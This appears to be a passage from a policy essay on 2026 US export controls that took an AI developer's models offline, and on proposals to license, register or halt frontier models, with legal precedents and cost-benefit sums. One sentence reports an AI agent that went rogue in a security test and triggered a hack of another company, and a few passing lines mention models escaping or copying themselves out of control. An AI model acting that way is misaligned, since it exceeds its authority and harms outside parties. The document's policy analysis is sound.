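A Harvard Law Review blog essay, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, examines the access theory most closely. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. So the theory depends on what counts as a release. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that does not reveal the underlying technology.

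Commerce could argue that a chatbot's answer is a deemed export because such copying, or distillation, reveals the technology, but this argument is weak. The regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously recover the program's source code from it.

Mayer Brown adds that BIS concluded in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and the opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export law, which would probably not have been needed if the law already covered it.

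Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", but he wrote that on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text makes the legal case look weaker. The department had decent authority over the model weights and over foreign staff who handle them, but poor authority over ordinary use, which it wanted to stop.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case without a ruling once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Commerce withdrew the controls without conceding that it had lacked the power to impose them, so it can use the same legal theory against another developer.

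### Frazier's four tests

Kevin Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, judged that the order fell short on publicity, prospectivity, legality and generality, though the evidence is stronger for some of these criticisms than for others.

The order does worst on publicity. Customers learned of it from Anthropic, and the public learned its wording four days later from a leak. Officials could have named the kind of capability that worried them without publishing the bypass, as with a classified threshold.

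On prospectivity, Frazier's claim that nobody had seen the order coming is too strong in Anthropic's case. A couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened the company with export controls because a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, and Anthropic had revoked the access. It therefore knew that officials might use export controls, but not what would prompt them to. The order was also prospective in the narrow sense of *Landgraf*, because it governed only future use. But if the government really had approved Fable's release, Anthropic has a much stronger complaint, because it would have done what the executive order invited developers to do and still lost its product three days after launch.

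Frazier's doubts about legality are well founded for the reasons above. He uses "generality" to mean treating like cases alike, which is closer to equal application. If the danger was a model skilled at hacking with a safeguard that users could bypass, other developers should have received letters too, but Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to send any. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in court with Anthropic over its supply-chain designation, publicly celebrated the order. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated.

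The request to OpenAI is the best evidence that officials were even-handed, because it shows they also worried about hacking skill in a rival's model. It is not conclusive, because the request concerned a new model, GPT-5.6, while GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws, was not restricted. Officials also threatened Anthropic with prosecution but only made a request of OpenAI. The administration would attribute that difference to Anthropic's refusal to cooperate. Anthropic denies that it refused, and nobody outside the calls can check.

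### The case for acting by letter

The administration can still make a reasonable argument. Attackers can use a bypass within hours of learning about it, while an ordinary rulemaking takes months. Publishing the evidence might have taught more people the technique. Congress had passed no law for halting a dangerous model, and Just Security concluded that, without broader safety rules, Commerce might have no alternative to issuing private directives to one company at a time. The testers insisted on further fixes, which suggests that they thought a problem remained. Even the left-leaning Center for American Progress acknowledged in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

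This argument justifies the first few days of the controls better than the rest. An official who fears an imminent attack can reasonably act first and explain later. But by 16 June the letter was public and Anthropic had described the technique in general terms, and the controls on Fable lasted another two weeks. Officials could have used that time to publish a standard, tell other developers whether it applied to them and say what would end the restriction. The four members of Congress asked for all three on 18 June.

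Export law also offered a more general option than a letter. Mayer Brown points out that BIS can use a holding category, 0Y521, to publish a control on a newly identified technology. Once officials had worked out which technical features worried them, they could have listed those features for every developer. A listing would not have resolved the doubt about whether access is an export, but it would have applied to all developers instead of singling out one company.

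The letter was also badly matched to its purpose. Rozenshtein noted that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Chatham House reported that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained that officials were ready to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use".

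### Licensing in practice

The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but for 18 days Anthropic needed a licence for every foreign user. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Critics on the left and right concluded that the administration was licensing models without saying so. The Center for American Progress argued that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It worried most about favouritism. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart, or delay one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested went ahead. Critics on the right, such as Frazier and Ball, worried more about arbitrary power and damage to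 business.

The best objection to the label is that OpenAI agreed. It also gave its own reason for a phased release, that tests cannot capture every way people might misuse a model. A real licensing system also has an application, published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. OpenAI had none of these, but that left it worse off than a licence applicant, who knows what to submit and when to expect an answer.

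Whether a company can refuse depends on what it expects to happen next. Let *d* be what it loses by complying, *L* what it would lose under an order, and *p* the chance that refusing brings one. It will comply when

pL > d.

OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days and Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19. If a day of either does the company equal harm, OpenAI should comply only if it thinks the chance of an order is above 13/19, or about 68%. But a shutdown cuts off people who already depend on the product, while a preview lets the company keep some customers. If a day of shutdown does twice as much harm, the threshold falls to about 34%. OpenAI could not have known either length in advance, but when officials approached it, Anthropic's models had already been offline for nearly two weeks.

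Before 12 June, a developer would probably have put *p* close to zero, since Washington had never used export controls this way. The letter to one company raised *p* for all the others, and Kessler raised it again at the July hearing. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the controls had "turned voluntary review into required oversight". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

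A request can be proper even if refusing it carries a penalty. Drivers slow down when a police officer waves at them because a fine may follow, and few of them mind, since the speed limit is posted. Developers in 2026 knew they could be penalized but had no published rule to consult. On Wertheimer's account, whether a threat is coercive also depends on what the company had a right to. By its own terms, the executive order issued shortly before created no duty to get permission, so a threat to take a model offline was coercive unless the danger justified an order anyway.

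American courts can sometimes treat an official's polite request as coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors that certain titles were objectionable, mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions and thanked them for their cooperation. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, although the commission had no power to ban a book. In 2024 the Court applied the same principle to a New York official accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. These cases protect speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Someone also has to sue. Legion had a written order it could challenge in court, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had only OpenAI's statement that it was acting at the government's request.

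## Licences and the power to halt a model

Congress could replace informal requests like the one to OpenAI with powers set out in a statute, of which there are four main kinds:

- **Registration:** the developer gives the government information about a model and can then release it.
- **Certification:** an outside examiner checks the model or the company against a standard. A law may require the certificate or only reward it.
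- **Licensing:** the developer must wait until an official approves the model.
- **A power to halt:** the developer can go ahead, but an official or a judge can order it to stop.

A model that needs a licence stays off the market until officials approve it, whereas a registered model can go on sale unless they halt it. Slow officials therefore hurt the developer under licensing but may hurt the public under a halt power. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is harder to classify. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Such a test works like a licence if officials can decide when it is finished.

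### The case for registration

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments still know too little about frontier models to write good rules for them. Hadfield, a legal scholar, first proposed a national registry in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Developers would disclose to the government, in confidence, how much compute and data they used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, what tests they ran and what they know about its abilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test, but they could face penalties for omissions or lies.

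The three proposed a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it because officials knew little about anything larger, and did not claim that danger began there.

Commercial customers would help enforce the scheme. A company that bought an unregistered model would face a penalty, much as an employer does if it fails to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Foreign developers would then have to register to sell to businesses, and officials would not have to pursue them abroad. If officials discovered a serious danger in a model, they could suspend its registration, and customers would have to stop using it. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's registration every time a customer sends the model a request.

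Registration with this feature includes a power to halt, because an official who finds "significant enough risks" can suspend a model. That official has much of the discretion of a licensing authority, so the registry would need the same rules on evidence and appeal. Checks by customers would also not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Still, registration would be a good first step for a government with few specialists, because its staff would learn what every developer is building before they had to judge any of it.

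### A licence step by step

A licence gives officials many more decisions to make, and they have some discretion at every step.

| Step | What happens | Where discretion enters |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer describes the model, its uses and its safeguards | Whether the application is complete, which usually starts the clock |
| Evidence | The developer submits test results, and officials may run their own tests | Which tests count and how much compute they may use |
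| Criteria | Officials compare the evidence with the legal standard | What a phrase such as "acceptable risk" means |
| Decision | Officials approve, refuse or ask for more | How long they take |
| Conditions | Officials may require filters, limit who can use the model or ask for reports | Whether similar models get similar conditions |
| Renewal | The developer applies again after a fixed period or a major update | Which updates are major |
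| Revocation | Officials withdraw approval | How much new evidence they need, and whether sales continue meanwhile |

Officials' discretion over whether an application is complete is easy to overlook. An agency with 60 days to decide could declare an application incomplete on day 59 and restart the 60-day period. A legislature could prevent this by requiring officials to list everything missing within one week. Licence conditions also need attention, because an official who would not dare to refuse a licence may attach a demand that the developer is too anxious to contest.

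### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes three American agencies as models for approving AI. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory research through human trials to review, and monitors it after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission to build a reactor and permission to operate it.

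The nuclear model suits frontier AI best if the danger begins during training. A developer would need one approval to start a large training run, after showing that it could contain the model and prevent its theft, and another to release the trained model. The FDA's approach would give officials more chances to intervene but would cause more delay. Aviation is a good model for regulating a finished product. Khan described Anthropic's June framework as an FAA-style testing regime.

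All three agencies have better evidence than an AI regulator would. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing, and a drug trial measures the effect of one substance on one disease. A frontier model has no single use, and nobody can fully explain how it works.

Aviation also shows what can go wrong when an agency has few applicants. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and the FAA has long relied on Boeing employees for much of its certification work. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. FAA officials had certified the plane without understanding the danger, because the people who understood it worked for Boeing.

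The order of approvals also matters when there are few applicants. A new drug usually has years of patent protection, so an extra month of review seldom decides which company leads the market. A frontier model may lead for only weeks, so an agency that reviews one developer's model in 30 days and a rival's in 60 could decide which of them wins customers. The agency should give similar models the same deadline and publish how long each review took.

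### Objections to licensing

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of heavy AI regulation, had opposed licensing even before the export controls on Anthropic's models. They had warned against the "FDA for AI" that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had called for. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, published in Out of Control, they wrote that an unexplained takedown was worse than an FDA's red tape. They expect companies to hold back new models if officials can remove one without saying why. They also point out that every model, like any software, will have vulnerabilities that need patches. A licensing agency that refused approval over any flaw would never approve anything, so it would have to state in advance how serious a flaw must be to block approval.

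A more basic objection is that nobody knows how to write that standard. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concludes that risk assessment is not yet good enough to avoid contested judgement calls. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh public risks against their own benefits.

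Licensing also applies before release, which matters because no halt order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, even if a legislature decides that models running on a company's own servers need only registration and a halt power.

### Free speech and licensing discretion

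American courts are especially suspicious of licences for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state's procedure could have kept a film off the screen for months. The Court held that a censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor must then prove that the law does not protect the film, and the judge must decide promptly.

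*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned the criteria for a licence. The mayor of Lakewood could refuse a newspaper its yearly permit for newsracks on public property just by stating that the permit was not in the public interest, and could add any conditions that seemed "necessary and reasonable". The Supreme Court struck down these provisions by 4–3. It worried that a paper needing the mayor's goodwill every year might soften its coverage, and that no court could detect this. A frontier developer that needed approval for every model would have a similar reason to change what its chatbot said about the president.

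But the Court distinguished the newsrack permit from ordinary rules with little connection to expression, such as those on building permits. So whether the two cases apply to AI depends on how closely releasing a model resembles publishing. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms that developers write but not a model's weights. They think it probably also covers text that people use a model to produce, though the model itself would have no speech rights.

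The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, argued that this stopped him from publishing his program. A federal trial judge agreed that source code, which programmers write and read, was protected speech. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges also ruled for him, because licensing officials had no firm deadline and almost unlimited discretion. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel had limited its decision to source code, so it might not have protected model weights, which are a long list of numbers that nobody can read as an argument.

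Mark and Scher argue that approval rules would probably survive even if courts decided that models are protected speech. Courts would treat such rules as an *administrative* prior restraint, which is lawful if the procedure has enough safeguards. A law that classified AI research as secret would be harder to defend, because judges would require proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect approval rules to face bigger obstacles in administrative law. An agency would need a new statute from Congress, and its rulemaking might be too slow for AI.

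Their argument is fairly convincing for tests of whether a model can hack computers or help make weapons. It is weaker for "harmful manipulation", one of the five risks in ARI's blueprint, because officials testing for it would have to judge how a model persuades people. A legislature could make the statute less likely to lose in court by writing *Freedman*'s deadline and burden of proof into it and leaving political content out of the criteria.

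### Who can order a halt

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the Commerce Department would have needed a federal court order to block a model, and Stanciuc reported that no other agency or official could have suspended one. This was consistent with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which warned against overly broad powers.

ARI would let senior officials issue an order before going to court. Congress would name their offices in the statute, and technical staff would advise them. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Either side could then appeal.

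Two House bills from July 2026 would also give an official the power to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* describes an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend or limit models. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the secretary of homeland security a similar power. It would also require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow or stop them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

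| Proposal | Who issues the order | Trigger | What the order can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | Release or use |
| ARI blueprint | Senior officials named in the statute | Risk or occurrence of severe harm that the standards did not anticipate | Development, internal use and release |
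| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, with the same dollar and casualty figures as Anthropic's draft | Use of the model, wholly or partly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | A "loss-of-control scenario" | Operation of the system, wholly or partly |
| Amodei's outline | The government, through a defined administrative process | Unacceptable risk to the public | Release, and training or use inside the company |

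The FRONTIER Act uses the same damage figures that critics attacked in Anthropic's draft. The more important difference is who has to act. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had up to 72 hours to report it to Commerce, which would then have had to prepare a court case. ARI's emergency order could have been issued and expired in that time.

The Kill Switch Act has a different weakness, which is that it defines a loss-of-control scenario broadly. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the definition covers a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test and triggered a hack of the AI startup Hugging Face. The definition fits that incident well, but models do unintended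 things every day, so the bill's reach depends largely on how officials decide which of them could cause the catastrophic harm the sponsors have in mind.

ARI's blueprint also allows a halt without an emergency. Developers would have to write the conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop until they resolved the dispute. Officials could find it easier to dispute a safeguard than to prove an emergency, so this kind of halt also needs a deadline and a judge.

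### Amodei's plan for a waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a five-part outline for federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators placed inside the companies, a limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier. He still opposed a general pause. His proposed halt power covers training and internal use, which makes it much wider than the one in his company's leaked draft six weeks earlier. He wanted a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also said federal law should mainly be a floor that states can exceed, and that a developer should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if it complied.

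The newest part is the waiting period. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. This is meant to prevent a series of models from each building its successor before anyone has understood the last one.

Lifland estimates that a wait of that length, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait, which he estimates would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland wants a longer wait.

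A fixed wait is fairer than a halt order in one respect, because every developer waits equally long and no official has to accuse anyone. Officials would still use discretion in deciding whether a model is "significantly" more capable and whether to extend the wait. The rule would also be hard to enforce from outside because a company could use the new model for its own research without customers noticing, which makes the embedded evaluators essential.

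### Court first or order first

Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the leaked draft's court-first design by comparing it with American law on urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but the standard for using it must not be so high that nobody did.

Mowshowitz replied that those hazards are ordinary, whereas a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent. He wanted officials to "take it down first and we argue about it later". He noted that under the workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, which in practice comes close to what he wanted. The government would still have little independent information, because its main source inside a company might be an evaluator the company had chosen.

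The opposing fear is that officials will use an emergency power arbitrarily, as Frazier (2026) thought they had in June, or against companies they dislike. Anthropic has stayed cautious about such powers. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays unnamed sources as saying that the company objected in Senate talks to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

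Requiring officials to go to court first may protect a company less than it seems to. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If those powers remain available, an official who expects to lose in court can send another letter like Lutnick's. A new halt power should therefore be the only way to take a domestic model offline for safety reasons, whether the government or the company has to go to court first.

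Experience with drug regulation is mildly reassuring. The US health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard, but must then offer the maker a prompt hearing. The secretary cannot delegate this decision. Secretaries have used the power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. But drug companies usually withdraw a dangerous product when the FDA asks, so the number of formal orders does not show how often the threat of one has worked.

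### Hearings after an emergency order

The US Constitution does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing documents, without letting him testify first. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure because he could have a full hearing later and recover any money owed to him. It told courts to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far a further safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

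The Court has often allowed officials to protect the public by acting before a hearing. In 1908 it held that Chicago could seize and destroy poultry it considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), it allowed the FDA to seize shipments of a vitamin supplement for misleading labels before any hearing, even though the supplement was harmless. In 1981 it upheld a law that let inspectors close a coal mine on the spot if it created an imminent danger. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days.

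The later hearing must come soon enough to matter. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted the suspension without a full hearing beforehand. But it ruled against the state because its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so the trainer might have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his case.

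An immediate order against a frontier model would probably satisfy *Mathews* if a hearing followed within days. Both the developer and the public could lose a great deal. The chance of error is high because the tests are new, but officials could easily reduce it by telling the developer what they found and giving its engineers a few hours to respond. They should skip that step only if the warning itself would increase the danger, for instance because the model is already copying itself.

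Mark and Scher add that a licensing law should state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Under American law, a company has a stronger claim to a hearing if it already holds an approval than if it only hopes for one. A legislature that wants quick decisions on new models can therefore use a simple procedure for applications and give more protection to models already on sale.

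### When halting first is worth it

Suppose that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm for each day it stayed in use, and that taking a harmless one offline would cost its developer and customers $50 million a day. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *D* the daily harm and *W* the daily cost of a wrongful halt. Halting it while a court considers the evidence is better if

pD > (1 − p)W, or p > W/(W + D).

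With these figures, the threshold is 50/10,050, or about 0.5%, so an official who was 99% sure that the model was harmless should still halt it. The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If a wrongful halt cost $500 million a day, the threshold would rise to nearly 5%. If instead the danger were only $100 million a day, the threshold would be 33%.

*D* includes only the harm that the halt would prevent. If attackers could do the same damage with a rival's model, as Anthropic said about Fable and GPT-5.5, *D* would be close to zero.

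The choice matters less if a court can rule quickly. At a 2% chance of danger, waiting a day for a judge costs a net $151 million on the original figures, while waiting six hours costs about $38 million. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest when harm does not build up steadily. For example, if a model could copy itself beyond its developer's control within an hour, even a six-hour wait could be too long.

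The legal test should also match the calculation. Under ARI's blueprint, a court would require substantial evidence of imminent severe *harm*. A judge who read this as requiring harm to be more likely than not would reject nearly every order the calculation supports. A statute could instead require substantial evidence of a stated level of *risk*.

### How false orders change the sum

The calculation assumes that officials act in good faith. Suppose that a share *s* of orders are pretexts, which officials issue against harmless models to punish or pressure a company, and that each costs society *H* a day. The average order is then worth

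(1 − s)[pD − (1 − p)W] − sH.

If honest officials act at a 1% chance of danger, an honest order is worth $50.5 million a day. If a pretextual order costs only the usual $50 million a day, the power does more good than harm until about half of all orders are pretexts. But a pretextual order may also lead companies that never receive one to stop criticising the government or to change their products to please it. If that raises *H*, the daily cost of a pretextual order, to $1 billion, the power does more harm than good once about one order in 20 is a pretext.

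If the law requires stronger evidence, the power to halt a model can remain worthwhile even when officials abuse it more often. If officials could act only once the chance of a catastrophe reached 5%, an honest order would be worth about $450 million a day, and the power would remain worthwhile until about 31% of orders were pretexts. But officials could not stop models with a 1% or 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so a legislature that trusts its officials less has to accept more danger from models.

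Other safeguards cost less. ARI's 72-hour limit would cap the cost of a wrongful halt at $150 million if the government never went to court. A 19-day halt, as long as Anthropic's shutdown, would cost $950 million at the same rate. The law should also forbid officials from issuing a new order on the same evidence. Otherwise they could renew a weak order every three days. A judge should see the secret evidence, and should also see the test results for comparable models to check for unequal treatment.

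Compensation would give officials another reason to check their evidence. If a court found that they had no reasonable basis for an order, the government could pay the developer part of its losses. It should not pay merely because a model turned out to be harmless. If each halted model had a 1% chance of being dangerous, about 99 out of 100 orders made in good faith would be against harmless models.

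Threats to halt a model are harder to control than orders to halt one. Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to halt a model first, but he also worries that they might threaten to use this power without ever issuing an order that a judge could review. A statute could require officials to record every request to delay or withdraw a model and send the record to an independent inspector within a day. The duty to report should fall on the official who made the request, because a developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the government might not complain.
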